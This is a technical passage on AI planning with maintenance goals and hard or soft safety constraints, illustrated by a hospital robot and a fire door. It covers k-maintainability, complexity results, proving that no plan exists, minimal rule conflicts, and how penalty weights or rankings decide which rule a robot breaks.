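Baral and colleagues therefore require the agent to restore the condition within *k* steps only when the environment does not interfere during those steps. They call a condition *k*-maintainable if some control achieves this.

### Control, closure and *k*-maintainability

A system has a finite set of states and a set of actions, some of which belong to the agent and some to the environment. The function Φ(*s*, *a*) gives the states that may result from action *a* in state *s*, and exo(*s*) is the set of exogenous events that may occur in *s*. A control *K* is a partial function from states to agent actions. The agent and the environment do not take turns, so several events may occur before the agent acts again.

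Let *S*₀ be the set of possible initial states and *E* the set of states in which the condition holds. The closure of *S*₀ contains every state the system can reach from *S*₀ if the agent follows *K* and events occur in any order. *K* *k*-maintains *E* if, from every state in the closure, following *K* without any events takes the system through a state in *E* within *k* steps, whatever the outcomes of the agent's actions.

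If an event interrupts a repair, the resulting state is also in the closure, so the control can restore the condition from there in *k* undisturbed steps. The count of steps restarts after each event.

Temporal logic can express the requirement if the model has a fact, `interfered`, that is true exactly in the states that an event has just produced. For *k* = 1 and a condition *f*, the formula is

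□(*f* ∨ ○(*f* ∨ interfered)).

In every state, either *f* holds, or *f* holds in the next state, or an event produces the next state. The general formula that Baral and colleagues give also accepts any state that an event has just produced. This allows the agent one step too many after each event.

Edsger Dijkstra described a similar property, self-stabilization, for distributed computer systems in 1974. A self-stabilizing system returns to a legitimate state after finitely many moves, whatever state it starts in. Researchers usually design the rules for such systems by hand and then prove that they work. Baral and colleagues construct the control automatically, but their control depends on the whole state, whereas a machine in a distributed system often has access only to its own state and those of its neighbours.

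### Stabilizability

Control theory has a related notion, stabilizability, that does not depend on pauses between events. A state is stabilizable with respect to *E* if some control ensures that every trajectory from that state visits *E* infinitely often and never reaches a state in which nothing more can happen. This is □◇ applied to all trajectories that the control permits.

A condition can have either property without the other, as two versions of the fire door show.

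| Situation | Stabilizable | Maintainable |
|---|---|---|
| The robot can close the door. Nurses can open it and can push one trolley after another through it. | no | yes, with *k* = 1 |
| Only an automatic closer can close the door, and nothing else can happen while it is open. | yes | no |

In the first case, an endless line of trolleys would keep the robot from ever closing the door, but the robot needs only one undisturbed step to close it. In the second, the door always closes, but the robot can't close it by itself. The definition of *k*-maintainability disregards all events during the *k* steps, including helpful ones.

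Nakamura and colleagues, who introduced maintainability in 2000, stated that every stabilizable set of states is also maintainable. Their proof treats every step of a trajectory that reaches *E* as the agent's action, although some steps may be events. Baral and colleagues corrected this in a 2008 paper, adding that the implication does hold if the agent has an action equivalent to each event, for example if the robot can also close the door.

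### Two buffers

The main example in the 2008 paper has two buffers that can each hold three objects. The environment inserts objects into the first buffer. The agent can move an object from the first buffer to the second, move one back, or process an object in the second, which removes it. A state ⟨*i*, *j*⟩ gives the number of objects in each buffer, so there are 16 states.

Suppose the agent must keep the first buffer empty. This is not stabilizable. If the agent moves objects whenever the second buffer has room, the system can repeat this cycle forever:

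⟨1, 2⟩ → insert → ⟨2, 2⟩ → move → ⟨1, 3⟩ → process → ⟨1, 2⟩

No other control does better, because the first buffer can become empty only when the agent moves the last object out of it, and the environment can always insert another object just before that. But the condition that the first buffer holds at most two objects is stabilizable. When the buffer is full, the environment can't insert anything, so the agent gets its turn and needs at most two actions to make room.

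Keeping the first buffer empty is 6-maintainable. In the worst state, ⟨3, 3⟩, the agent processes three objects to clear the second buffer and then moves three across. No control can reduce this number by keeping the second buffer from filling up. Let *J* be the largest number of objects the second buffer ever holds under a given control. Insertions can fill the first buffer while the second holds *J*, so ⟨3, *J*⟩ is in the closure. From there, the agent has to move three objects without exceeding *J* in the second buffer, so it also has to process three.

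If the agent must empty both buffers, the choice of control does matter. Each object in the first buffer requires two actions and each object in the second requires one, so the agent needs 2*i* + *j* actions from ⟨*i*, *j*⟩, or nine from ⟨3, 3⟩. But if the system starts in ⟨1, 1⟩ and the agent always processes before it moves anything, the second buffer never holds more than one object. The worst state in the closure is then ⟨3, 1⟩, so seven actions are enough.

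For buffers of capacity *max*, the same argument gives 2·*max* + 1, which is the smallest *k* that Baral and colleagues report for their experiments. They give the same figure for experiments that start in ⟨3, 5⟩, but it is too low there because insertions can lead to ⟨*max*, 5⟩ before the agent acts, and the agent then needs 2·*max* + 5 steps.

### Making room for repairs

The guarantee is of little use if the environment never pauses for *k* steps, but the designer can sometimes ensure that it does. Nakamura and colleagues point out that if each step takes at most *t* time units, a system can restrict outside events to one every *k*·*t* units. If moving or processing an object takes ten seconds, a limit of one insertion per minute leaves enough time to empty the first buffer between insertions. Similarly, after an update, some databases block further updates until automatic rules have made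 the data consistent again.

Where the designer can't impose such a limit, the agent may still cope with a few events. Nakamura and colleagues call a set of states (*k*, *l*)-supportable if the agent reaches *E* within *k* transitions whenever at most *l* of them are events. With *l* = 0, this is *k*-maintainability. In the buffer example, an insertion adds three transitions: the insertion itself, another move and another processing action. The first buffer is therefore empty within nine transitions if at most one of them is an insertion.

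### Constructing a control

The method that Nakamura and colleagues proposed in 2000 takes the shortest path to *E* from each state it reaches, so it can miss a control that exists. In an example from the 2008 paper, with names added for the states, a robot must be able to get back to its charger. From the ward, it can get there in two steps by the lift or in three by a corridor and a ramp. A power cut may strand the robot in the lift, where it can do nothing. The method chooses the lift, finds that an event can strand the robot, and reports failure without trying the ramp.

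Baral and colleagues instead work out what the robot can't be sure of. For each state *s* and each number *i* from 0 to *k*, the fact out(*s*, *i*) means that the control can't guarantee reaching *E* from *s* within *i* undisturbed steps. In simplified form, their rules are:

- out(*s*, 0) holds for every state *s* outside *E*.
- For *s* outside *E*, out(*s*, *i*) holds if every available agent action has a possible outcome *s*′ with out(*s*′, *i* − 1).
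- out(*s*, *k*) holds if an event can lead from *s* to a state *s*′ with out(*s*′, *k*).
- out(*s*, *i*) holds if out(*s*, *i* + 1) holds.
- It is a contradiction if out(*s*, *k*) holds for an initial state *s*.

These rules are Horn clauses, which have the form "if all these facts hold, then so does this one". A program can apply them repeatedly until they produce no new facts, without guessing or backtracking. The result for the robot with *k* = 3 is as follows.

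| State | out(*s*, *i*) holds for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| stranded in lift | 0, 1, 2, 3 | no action is available |
| lift | 0, 1, 2, 3 | a power cut can strand the robot |
| ward | 0, 1, 2 | the route by the ramp takes three steps |
| corridor | 0, 1 | two steps remain |
| ramp | 0 | one step remains |
| charger | none | the state is in *E* |

The ward has no mark for 3, so a 3-maintaining control exists. To build it, the program chooses in each state an action that leads closer to *E* according to these marks. In the ward, it chooses the action that leads to the corridor. If the ward had only the lift, the rules would produce out(ward, 3), a contradiction, and the program would report that no control exists.

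The method takes time proportional to *k* times the size of the system when the input lists every state. It can also determine whether any finite *k* is enough, by setting *k* to the number of states. Baral and colleagues give a faster algorithm for that question, but as printed it can give a wrong answer. Suppose the lift is the only way to the charger and the robot can go back and forth between the ward and the corridor. The algorithm rules out the lift because of the power cut. But it keeps the ward and the corridor, since each has an action that leads to the other, and reports that the condition is maintainable even though the robot can only go back and forth between them.

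### How hard the problem is

Listing every state is practical for two small buffers but not for a hospital with 30 doors, which has over a billion combinations of open and closed doors. Models usually describe states by variables instead, which makes the input much shorter but the problem much harder relative to the input's length.

| | States listed | States described by variables |
|---|---|---|
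| With exogenous events | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| No events, actions with several outcomes | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| No events, deterministic actions | NL-complete | PSPACE-complete |

P-complete problems are solvable in polynomial time, and NL-complete ones are probably easier. EXPTIME-complete problems provably need exponential time in the worst case. The PSPACE-complete case is as hard as classical planning. Without events, a maintaining control amounts to a strong plan, which is one that succeeds whatever the outcomes of its actions.

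Baral and colleagues prove that asking only for quick repairs does not make the problem easier if events are possible. The problem is just as hard even with *k* = 1, deterministic actions and a single exogenous event, because that event can play the role of uncertain outcomes and can break a long repair into one-step pieces. Without events, a small fixed *k* makes the problem easier.

### Experiments

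Baral and colleagues tested several implementations on the buffer example, with both buffers empty as the goal. The table gives the time in seconds to find out whether a control exists, starting from ⟨3, 5⟩. In both columns, *k* is the smallest number that works.

| Method | Capacity 20, *k* = 45 | Capacity 30, *k* = 65 |
|---|---|---|
| general logical formula, solver zChaff | 897 | out of memory |
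| Horn clauses written out in full, solver DLV | 12 | out of memory |
| dedicated algorithm in Java | 161 | 1,319 |
| general rules with variables, solver DLV | 3.6 | 18 |

For the general formula, the program spent 894 of the 897 seconds writing the solver's input and the rest waiting for the answer. The dedicated algorithm was also slow, which Baral and colleagues attribute to the data structures in their Java program. The fastest approach was to give DLV a short set of rules with variables and have it fill in the states.

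These tests, which ran on a desktop computer with 512 MB of memory, show that an existing logic solver can handle the task without special programming. They provide little evidence about larger problems, because the system has only 961 states even with a capacity of 30, and all the tests use the same simple domain.

### What *k*-maintainability guarantees

A control that *k*-maintains a closed fire door can leave the door open for up to *k* undisturbed steps at a time, or longer if events keep interrupting, and there is no limit on how often this happens. The robot may open the door itself, because the definition requires only that the control lead back to a closed door from every state in the closure. A robot that opens the door on every round and then closes it satisfies this requirement.

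Restoring a condition after it lapses is acceptable for an inbox or a dirty room, where a brief lapse does little damage and a repair undoes it, but not for a fire door, because closing the door again does not undo the damage smoke did while it was open.

The definition is much stricter if the maintained condition is impossible to restore. If the condition is "the patient is alive", no control can make it true again once it is false, so the closure cannot include any state in which the patient is dead. If the condition holds at the start, *k*-maintaining it then means keeping it true in every state, whatever events occur. An engineer can therefore use *k*-maintainability to guard against irreversible harm only if the model represents the harm and the condition refers to the harm rather than to the door.

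### Controls that prevent every violation

The alternative is to look for a control that never reaches a forbidden state. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, study this problem to test controls learned by a neural network. Their models use actions that may have several outcomes instead of separate events, and the control has to be safe for every outcome. They call a state safe if some control avoids every forbidden state from there on. The learned control has a fault if, in a safe state, it takes an action that may lead to an unsafe one.

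The optimal value *V*(*s*) is 1 if *s* is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Forbidden states have the value 1, and for all other states,

*V*(*s*) = min over actions *a* of max over outcomes *s*′ of *V*(*s*′).

The agent picks the action with the best worst-case outcome. One way to compute this is to start from the forbidden states and work backward, marking a state unsafe once every action available in it can lead to an unsafe state. Like solving the Horn clauses, this requires no guessing, and it takes time proportional to the number of transitions. But it failed on the benchmarks of Schmalz and Jain because there were exponentially many forbidden states, and the program ran out of memory while listing them.

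An earlier algorithm, TarjanSafe, searches forward from the state in question and often looks at only a few states, but it may visit the same state many times. Schmalz and Jain construct a problem with 2*d* + 2 states in which it follows 2*ᵈ* paths. With *d* = 30, that is over a billion paths through 62 states. Their algorithm, iPI, starts with some control and follows it. When iPI finds that an action may lead to an unsafe state, it tries another action in its place and leaves the rest of the control unchanged. Its worst-case time is polynomial in the number of states.

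In experiments with models of up to 80 integer variables, iPI decided almost all cases within a second. TarjanSafe was about as fast on the older benchmarks. On a new benchmark, in which a bird must fly past obstacles forever, iPI scaled exponentially better than TarjanSafe at confirming that states were safe.

This stricter approach works only if the agent can prevent the violations. If a nurse may open the fire door at any time, an engineer can model this by adding an open door to the possible outcomes of every action. If an open door is forbidden, every state is then unsafe and no control exists. If the robot must instead avoid being stranded in the lift, it only has to stay out of the lift. A safe control need not accomplish anything. The robot can stay safe by shuttling between the ward and the corridor, but to *k*-maintain being at the charger it has to go there.

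Other recent work combines safety with a task. *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (2024) uses rules and constraints to describe controls for a whole class of problems. The rules propose actions, and the control rejects any action with a possible outcome that satisfies a constraint. If every reachable dead end satisfies at least one constraint, the control never enters a dead end. For the robot, the single constraint "in the lift" would be enough, since a power cut could strand it there, making that state as bad as a dead end.

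*LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments* (2024) keeps the actions of the agent and the environment separate, as *k*-maintainability does. Its method starts from a program in Golog, an agent language that lets the programmer leave choices open, and looks for a way to make these choices that satisfies an LTLf formula whatever the environment does. At each point, the control selects a set of permitted actions, which must include everything the environment could do, so the agent can't rely on the environment not to interfere. The method assumes that the environment eventually stops acting, which excludes the endlessly flooded inbox. A *k*-maintaining control doesn't need this assumption, but it guarantees nothing while the flood continues.

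### Maintenance goals in agent programming

Programmers of software agents also use maintenance goals, usually as instructions for a running agent rather than as properties to prove in advance. *Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems* writes such a goal as M(*x*, *m*, *s*, *f*), where *x* is the agent, *m* is the condition to maintain, and *s* and *f* are the goal's success and failure conditions. When the agent believes *m* is false, it adopts a recovery goal, an ordinary goal to make *m* true again.

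A reactive agent acts only after *m* has become false. A proactive agent also acts when it predicts that *m* will become false. Duff, Harland and Thangarajah developed this form in *On proactivity and maintenance goals* (2006). Suppose a robot has to keep its battery from running flat. A reactive robot responds only when the battery is empty and it can no longer move. A proactive robot estimates how much charge its next delivery will use and recharges first if there is not enough.

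If the robot can't predict its consumption, the programmer can make the condition more cautious, for example by requiring a charge of at least 20 per cent. The robot then reacts when the charge falls below that level, which works only if 20 per cent is enough to reach the charger from everywhere the robot may go. Temporary violations of the cautious condition are harmless as long as they never lead to a violation of the real one.

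Lookahead lets an agent avoid some violations that a reactive agent would have to repair, but its value depends on the prediction method, which the designer must supply. A robot that predicts battery use but not power cuts would still take the lift. Unlike a *k*-maintaining control, a recovery goal comes with no proof that the agent can achieve it or of how many steps that would take. Both approaches depend on what the agent knows about the current state. If a faulty sensor reports that the fire door is closed, the agent adopts no recovery goal and the door stays open.

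## When a constraint leaves no plan for the goal

Sometimes no plan satisfies both the goal and the hard constraints. The planner then reports failure, and its report is the same for four different causes:

- The goal is unreachable anyway. The side entrance is locked and the fire door is jammed, so the robot could not get to the ward even without any rules.
- The goal conflicts with the constraints. The side entrance is locked and the fire door works, but the rule is that it stay closed.
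- The constraints conflict with each other. One rule keeps the fire door closed at all times, and another requires the robot to test the door by opening it once.
- A constraint is already false at the start. A porter has left the fire door open, so no plan can satisfy "always closed".

An engineer can tell these cases apart by checking the constraints in the initial state, then solving the problem once without the constraints and once without the goal.

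| Cause | Does the initial state break a constraint? | Goal without constraints | Constraints without goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| goal unreachable anyway | no | no plan | plan |
| goal and constraints conflict | no | plan | plan |
| constraints conflict with each other | no | plan | no plan |
| constraint false at the start | yes | plan | no plan |

Several causes can occur together, so all three tests are worth running. The last test also fails if a single constraint is impossible by itself, such as visiting a room the robot cannot enter, so the engineer should try each constraint alone too.

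If all the constraints are safety properties, the last test needs no search, because the empty plan satisfies them if any plan does. So if the constraints conflict even without the goal, either one of them is false at the start or at least one requires something to happen, like the rule about testing the door.

The remedies differ too. A mechanic has to fix a jammed door, and the people who wrote contradictory rules have to revise them. If the door was open at the start, someone can close it before the robot sets off, or replace the rule with a don't-disturb constraint. If the goal conflicts with the constraints, someone has to decide whether to give up the delivery or one of the rules.

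### Why a failed search proves little

A planner can show that a plan exists by producing one, which a validator can check step by step, but to show that none exists it has to rule out every sequence of actions. The search is finite because a shortest plan never returns to the same state with the same obligations, though *n* facts allow 2ⁿ states.

Deciding whether a classical problem has no plan is PSPACE-complete, just like deciding whether it has one. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) point out in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* that a proof that no plan exists can be exponentially long unless NP equals PSPACE, which most computer scientists doubt. If every unsolvable problem had a short proof that a program could check quickly, unsolvability would be in NP, and so would everything else in PSPACE. Some plans are exponentially long too, but most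 are short.

A planner that runs out of time has therefore proved nothing. The rules of a 2016 competition on detecting unsolvable problems reflected this. According to the event's website, *Unsolvability International Planning Competition*, each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory to answer "solvable", "unsolvable" or "unknown". Only unsolvable problems earned points. The organisers included solvable ones to deter planners from answering "unsolvable" whenever a search became difficult, and they disqualified a planner from a whole domain for calling a solvable problem in it unsolvable. The same mistake would be serious in the hospital, because people might give up the fire door rule even though a plan that obeyed it existed.

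Planners designed to find plans are poor at detecting that no plan exists. In *Fast Detection of Unsolvable Planning Instances Using Local Consistency*, Bäckström, Jonsson and Ståhlberg (2013) ran some of the most commonly used planners on a set of unsolvable problems, and the planners recognised only one as unsolvable. The paper's method, which examines simplified versions of a problem that keep only some of its variables, recognised them all.

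Removing variables is sound because any plan for the full model still works in the smaller one. Suppose a hospital's side entrance is locked, its fire door must stay closed, and it has 30 other doors. An engineer can leave out the 30 doors and keep only the robot's position, the fire door and the lock on the side entrance, which gives 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 states. If this small model has no plan, the full model has none either. If the small model has a plan, the full model may or may not have one.

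*Fast Downward Dead-End Pattern Database* (Pommerening and Seipp, 2016) describes a competition entry that applies the same reasoning to single states, discarding a state during the search if its simplified version cannot reach the goal. The most successful entry was Aidos, which combines existing techniques with three new ones (Seipp, Pommerening and colleagues, 2016, *Fast Downward Aidos*). According to its code page, *Fast Downward Aidos* (2020), each of Aidos's three variants proved more problems unsolvable than any other competitor.

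### Certificates that others can check

An inductive invariant can prove, without listing states, that no plan exists. It is a condition that holds at the start, that every permitted action preserves and that no goal state satisfies. With the side entrance locked, one such condition is "the side entrance is locked, the fire door is closed and the robot is not in the ward". A checker only has to test the condition against the initial state, each permitted action and the goal.

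Finding the condition can be much harder than checking it. Wang and Abdulaziz describe a test domain in which an agent mends fuses in a dark cellar by the light of matches. The invariant that rules out a plan is 2*m* < *f*, where *m* is the number of matches and *f* the number of fuses, which means there are too few matches. nuXmv, a verification program that looks for invariants, did very well in two other domains but had trouble finding this one.

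Their own system handles actions with durations. It translates the planning problem into a network of automata with clocks. A fast model checker searches the network and produces a certificate, which a separate program checks. Bugs in the model checker can't make the system accept a false claim, because the translation and the certificate checker both have machine-checked proofs of correctness. AI wrote over 99 per cent of the 15,800 lines that extend the formal development to numbers. The proofs don't cover the program that writes out the actions for all objects, so that program must be trusted. They also require that numbers be integers, that invariant conditions not contain "or", and that no action overlap with another run of itself.

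### The smallest sets of rules that conflict

A proof that no plan exists does not tell the hospital which rules are responsible. Suppose the side entrance is unlocked again, and the robot starts in the depot with 5 units of charge. Each move from one place to another uses 1 unit, and opening a door uses none. The hospital has three rules:

- c1: the fire door is always closed.
- c2: the robot never enters the yard.
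- c3: the charge never falls below 2.

| Rules in force | Route to the ward | Charge on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| c1 | yard | 1 |
| c2, c3 or both | fire door | 4 |
| c1 and c2 | none, since each route breaks a rule | |
| c1 and c3 | none, since the yard route leaves only 1 unit | |
| all three | none | |

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) defines a minimal conflict as a set of requirements that no plan can satisfy together, but where removing any one of them makes a plan possible. Here the minimal conflicts are {c1, c2} and {c1, c3}. The set of all three is also a conflict, but not a minimal one. A minimal repair is a set of requirements that makes a plan possible if all of them are dropped, but not if only some are. The hospital has two minimal repairs, dropping c1 or dropping both c2 and c3.

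A plan exists exactly when the remaining rules contain no minimal conflict, so a repair must remove at least one rule from each minimal conflict. The set of removed rules is called a hitting set, and the minimal repairs are the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts. Dropping c1 resolves both conflicts. A hospital that keeps c1 must drop c2 to resolve one conflict and c3 to resolve the other.

A program can find one minimal conflict by leaving out the rules in turn. Without c1 there is a plan, so c1 belongs to the conflict and the program puts it back. Without c2 there is still no plan, so the program leaves c2 out permanently. Leaving out c3 as well would allow a plan, so the program puts c3 back. The result is {c1, c3}. If the program had tried c3 before c2, it would have found {c1, c2}.

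Several of these steps need a proof that no plan exists, so counting a timeout as "no plan" can produce a wrong result. For example, if the planner ran out of time on c1 alone, the program would report that the fire door rule by itself prevents the delivery, even though the robot could have gone through the yard.

### Computing every conflict

The number of minimal conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of requirements. One problem that Fouilhé and colleagues used had 19 goals, 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal repairs.

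Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020), in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, proposed computing the conflicts to answer users' questions about a plan. If the robot goes through the fire door, a user may ask why the plan does not keep it closed. The answer is that in every plan that keeps the door closed, the robot enters the yard and lets its charge fall below 2. Showing the user only one of those plans would leave open whether a better one exists.

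Their first method called a planner separately for each set of requirements it tested. In the same year, *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies*, by Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues, replaced these calls with a single search. One version builds a compact representation of every state the agent can reach within its budget, then checks whether any of those states satisfies a given set of requirements. On 1,600 problems where the budget equalled the cost of the best known plan, the older method found all the minimal conflicts in 901 cases and this version did so in 1,533.

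The second paper also covers requirements in LTLf, including all but one of PDDL3's preference forms, by translating each into an automaton. An engineer can use it for hard rules by treating the delivery as a fixed goal and c1, c2 and c3 as the requirements to compare. Temporal requirements limit how far the method scales. In the blocks world, it solved ten problems with one temporal requirement, three with five and none with eight or more, but in TPP, the purchasing domain, it still solved eight problems with ten requirements. A hospital with dozens of rules may have to work from a few conflicts rather than the full list. *Iterative Oversubscription Planning with Goal-Conflict Explanations*, by Eifler, Fišer and colleagues, uses approximation to handle larger problems.

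### Do the explanations help people decide?

Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, asked volunteers recruited online to find the best compromise among conflicting requirements. Each requirement was worth points, and a higher total earned a larger bonus. The study had 100 participants in each of three domains. In each domain, half the participants could ask why a plan left out a requirement or why there was no plan.

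| Domain | Requirements | Minimal conflicts | Advantage of the group with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| a family's afternoon | 13 | 25 | significant throughout |
| parcel transport | 15 | 37 | significant from 15 minutes on |
| Mars rover | 14 | 102 | not significant |

The researchers excluded people in the explanation group who never asked a question. These people may have been less engaged, and the other group had no matching filter, so part of the advantage could come from this exclusion.

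In the 2026 study by Fouilhé and colleagues, all 131 participants could get explanations, but they asked for them in one of two ways. One group chose from fixed questions and received answers built from templates. The other chatted with a language model, which passed questions to the program that computes conflicts and put the results into ordinary sentences. The second group found the explanations more helpful, but its plans were hardly better, averaging 20.8 points out of 27 against 20.5 for the first group.

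The language model, GPT-4.1-mini, correctly identified the type and subject of 91 out of 100 sampled questions. A current model would probably do better. Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure whether the summaries were correct, which would matter more for safety rules. If a summary listed "drop c2" as a repair but omitted c3, the hospital would open the yard to the robot and still have no plan.

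### Changing the starting state or the model

Changing the initial state, rather than giving up a rule, can also make a plan possible. In *Coming Up with Good Excuses*, Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues (2010) look for such changes and call them excuses, since they let a robot report that it could do the job if, say, the kitchen door were unlocked.

In their example, a robot in room 0 must get to room 1. The door to room 1 is locked, and its key is in room 2. The door to room 2 is locked as well, and its key is in room 1. The robot could succeed if the first door were unlocked, if that door's key were in room 0 or if the second door were unlocked. Göbelbecker and colleagues narrow down the possibilities in stages:

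- An excuse may not delete objects or change facts that contribute to the goal, so "if I were already in room 1" does not count.
- An acceptable excuse contains no unnecessary changes. Moving both keys to room 0 is not acceptable, because moving one is enough.
- A good excuse is one that no other excuse explains further. "The first door is unlocked" is not good, because the robot could unlock that door itself if it had the key. Two excuses that explain each other, such as having the second door unlocked and having its key, both count as good.
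- A perfect excuse is the cheapest good one, given a cost for each change.

A planner can do most of the search for an excuse, meaning a change to the initial state that would make the goal reachable. The method adds actions that make such changes, allows them only before the first ordinary action, and penalizes them so heavily that the planner uses as few as possible. In theory, finding an excuse is no harder than planning itself if the number of new objects is limited, but the problem is undecidable if an excuse may include any number of them. In tests, the faster of two configurations found excuses for most flawed logistics and rover problems within seconds. It often took minutes on storage problems and failed on the largest.

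In the charge example, an excuse can resolve one of the conflicts without breaking a rule. If the hospital first charged the robot to 6 units, the robot would arrive through the yard with 2, so c1 and c3 would be compatible. No amount of charge would resolve the conflict between c1 and c2, because the yard would still be forbidden.

The method does not distinguish dangerous changes from safe ones. If the rule allows a fire door to be open during an alarm, then "the alarm is sounding" is an excuse, and the engineer has to exclude it or give it a very high cost.

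In *Calculating Optimal Corrections for Unsolvable Planning Problems* (2025), Welt, Lodemann and colleagues change the model itself, looking for the smallest set of non-goal variables whose removal makes the problem solvable. Their program collects conflicts one at a time, computes a smallest hitting set and tests whether removing it is enough. On problems adapted from the 2016 competition, it found a smallest correction in 329 cases, compared with 50 for trying every set in order of size.

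Welt and colleagues treat an unsolvable problem as a likely modelling error, such as an overly strict precondition. But a compiler like TCORE enforces a safety rule by adding such a precondition. If the program removed the variable for the fire door, every condition on the door would disappear and the robot would go through as if the door weren't there. The smallest correction is also not necessarily the safest. In the charge example, the repair that drops the fewest rules drops the one about the fire door.

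### Refusing, asking, doing part of the task or relaxing a rule

Once the planner has proved that no plan satisfies everything, the robot can respond in four ways.

| Response | Charge example | Who decides | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| refuse | stay in the depot | whoever made the rules hard | the ward goes without the package |
| report the conflict and ask | offer the two minimal repairs | whoever answers | the answer comes too late or from the wrong person |
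| do part of the task | take the package to the loading bay, where someone can collect it | whoever defined the parts | a half-finished job may be worse than none |
| relax a rule | open the fire door | whoever ranked or priced the rules in advance | the ranking does not suit the situation |

Asking lets someone who knows the circumstances decide, but that person also needs the authority to do so. A nurse waiting for the package, for example, may gladly agree to open a fire door that is the safety officer's responsibility. The minimal conflicts help identify whom to ask because they list the rules involved.

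Weld and Etzioni's agent refuses an order if it would have to violate a don't-disturb constraint to carry it out. If the order conflicts with a restore constraint, which applies only at the end of the plan, the agent relaxes the constraint and carries out the order.

Weld and Etzioni's procedure can leave a mess even when another plan would leave none. It first finds a safe plan for the goal and only then adds steps to clean up. If the first phase chooses an action whose mess can't be undone, the planner abandons that part of the cleanup and does not go back to look for a cleaner action. Going back would fix the problem, but Weld and Etzioni warn that the planner might then have to search through every way of achieving the goal.

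A robot should not respond to a planner timeout as it would to a proof that no plan can reach the goal under its rules. If it may relax a rule whenever its planner fails to find a plan in time, it may open the fire door just because the search was difficult. When the planner returns "unknown", the robot can ask for more time or for help, but it has no evidence that the rule prevents it from reaching the goal.

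Refusing can itself cause harm. Weld and Etzioni take their title from Isaac Asimov's First Law, which also forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. They agree that inaction can be just as dangerous as action. They considered making an agent responsible for preventing harm by others, but expected users to find such an agent extremely annoying. It might also neglect useful work to keep looking for dangers.

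A narrower solution is to treat the delivery as one more requirement when computing the conflicts. If the package contains an antidote, the hospital can add c4, "the robot reaches the ward in time". The minimal conflicts become {c1, c2, c4} and {c1, c3, c4}, and dropping c4, which means refusing the delivery, becomes a third minimal repair. The hospital then has to weigh refusal against an open fire door or a trip through the yard on a low battery, instead of refusing by default when nobody decides.

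Refusing is also riskier once the robot is on its way. Suppose only c1 and c3 apply and the robot sets off through the yard with 6 units of charge. It reaches the side entrance with 3 left and finds it locked. Going back to the depot would use all 3, which c3 forbids, so the robot can obey its rules only by staying outside with the package. The designer has to check that stopping is acceptable wherever the robot may have to stop, or provide a fallback, such as calling a porter to fetch the robot.

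## Strict priorities and weighted penalties

Minimal conflicts show which rules clash, but not which one the robot should break. For the robot to decide without asking, someone has to specify in advance how much each rule matters. The hospital can assign a penalty to each violation and have the planner look for the plan with the lowest total penalty. Or it can rank its aims in a lexicographic order, in which a lower aim matters only when choosing between plans that are equal on all higher ones.

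### Preferences and the plan metric

PDDL3 uses prices. This problem file makes the fire door rule a preference and charges 10 for breaking it:

```
(:constraints
  (preference fire-rule (always (door-closed))))
(:metric minimize
  (+ (total-time) (* 10 (is-violated fire-rule))))
```

A preference can't make a plan invalid. It affects only the metric, a number that the planner tries to minimise or maximise. Several preferences can share a name, so the expression `(is-violated fire-rule)` gives the number of preferences named `fire-rule` that the plan violates. Gerevini and Long give unnamed preferences a weight of 1.

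The position of `forall` affects the count. Suppose the hospital has 20 fire doors:

```
(preference fire-rule (forall (?d - door) (always (closed ?d))))
(forall (?d - door) (preference fire-rule (always (closed ?d))))
```

The first line is a single preference, so a robot that opens all 20 doors gets the same penalty as a robot that opens one. The second line creates 20 preferences, so each door the robot opens adds to the penalty.

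In an example from Gerevini and Long, someone has three jobs to finish and would also like a coffee break, preferably with colleagues, and time to review a paper. The metric adds a penalty of 5 for each hour, 4 for missing the colleagues, 2 for having no break and 1 for not reviewing the paper. A four-hour plan that violates all three preferences has a total penalty of 27, while an eight-hour plan that satisfies them all has a total of 40. Violating all three preferences adds only 7, so satisfying them can justify one extra hour but not two.

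### What price keeps the fire door closed

Suppose each action takes one minute and opening the fire door adds a penalty of *w*. The route through the door costs 2 + *w* and the route through the yard costs 4, so the robot is certain to take the yard only if *w* is greater than 2. If building work lengthens the yard route to 40 moves, *w* has to be greater than 38. With the penalty of 10 in the file above, the robot obeys the rule before the building work and breaks it afterwards, although an open fire door is just as dangerous as before.

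Whoever sets the penalty therefore has to know the longest detour the robot may ever face. Gerevini and Long note that to give a constraint priority over a cost such as time, its weight must exceed any possible value of that cost, which "might not be possible to determine".

The metric also counts a broken `always` only once. If the robot has to cross between the depot and the ward *n* times in one plan, going through the yard takes 4*n* minutes. If it opens the fire door and leaves it open, the crossings take *n* + 1 minutes, and the plan incurs a single penalty *w*. Breaking the rule therefore gives a lower total whenever *w* < 3*n* − 1. With a penalty of 10, the robot obeys the rule on a day with three crossings and breaks it on a day with four. Once the robot has opened the door, closing it or going back to the yard does not improve the metric, because further violations add no penalty.

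Gerevini and Long list degrees of violation as a possible extension, such as how long an `always` constraint is broken or by how much the plan misses a deadline. PDDL3 already partly supports this, because a preference can also be part of an action's preconditions, and the metric then counts a violation each time the agent performs the action without satisfying the preference. If most actions have the precondition `(preference shut (door-closed))`, the plan incurs a penalty for each of them that the robot begins while the door is open. The engineer has to leave this preference out of *close door*, or the plan would also incur a penalty for closing the door.

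### Weld and Etzioni's ranking

A lexicographic order compares plans by a list of violations, with the most important first. The better plan is the one with the smaller number at the first place where the lists differ. If the hospital ranks the door rule above time, the route through the fire door has the list (1, 2) and the route through the yard has (0, 4). The yard route is better, and it would still be better at (0, 40).

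Weld and Etzioni proposed an early ranking of this kind, with don't-disturb constraints first, then the user's goal, then restore constraints. The top level works exactly like a hard constraint, because doing nothing always satisfies it. If carrying out an order would break a don't-disturb constraint, the best plan in this ranking is therefore to do nothing, which amounts to refusing the order.

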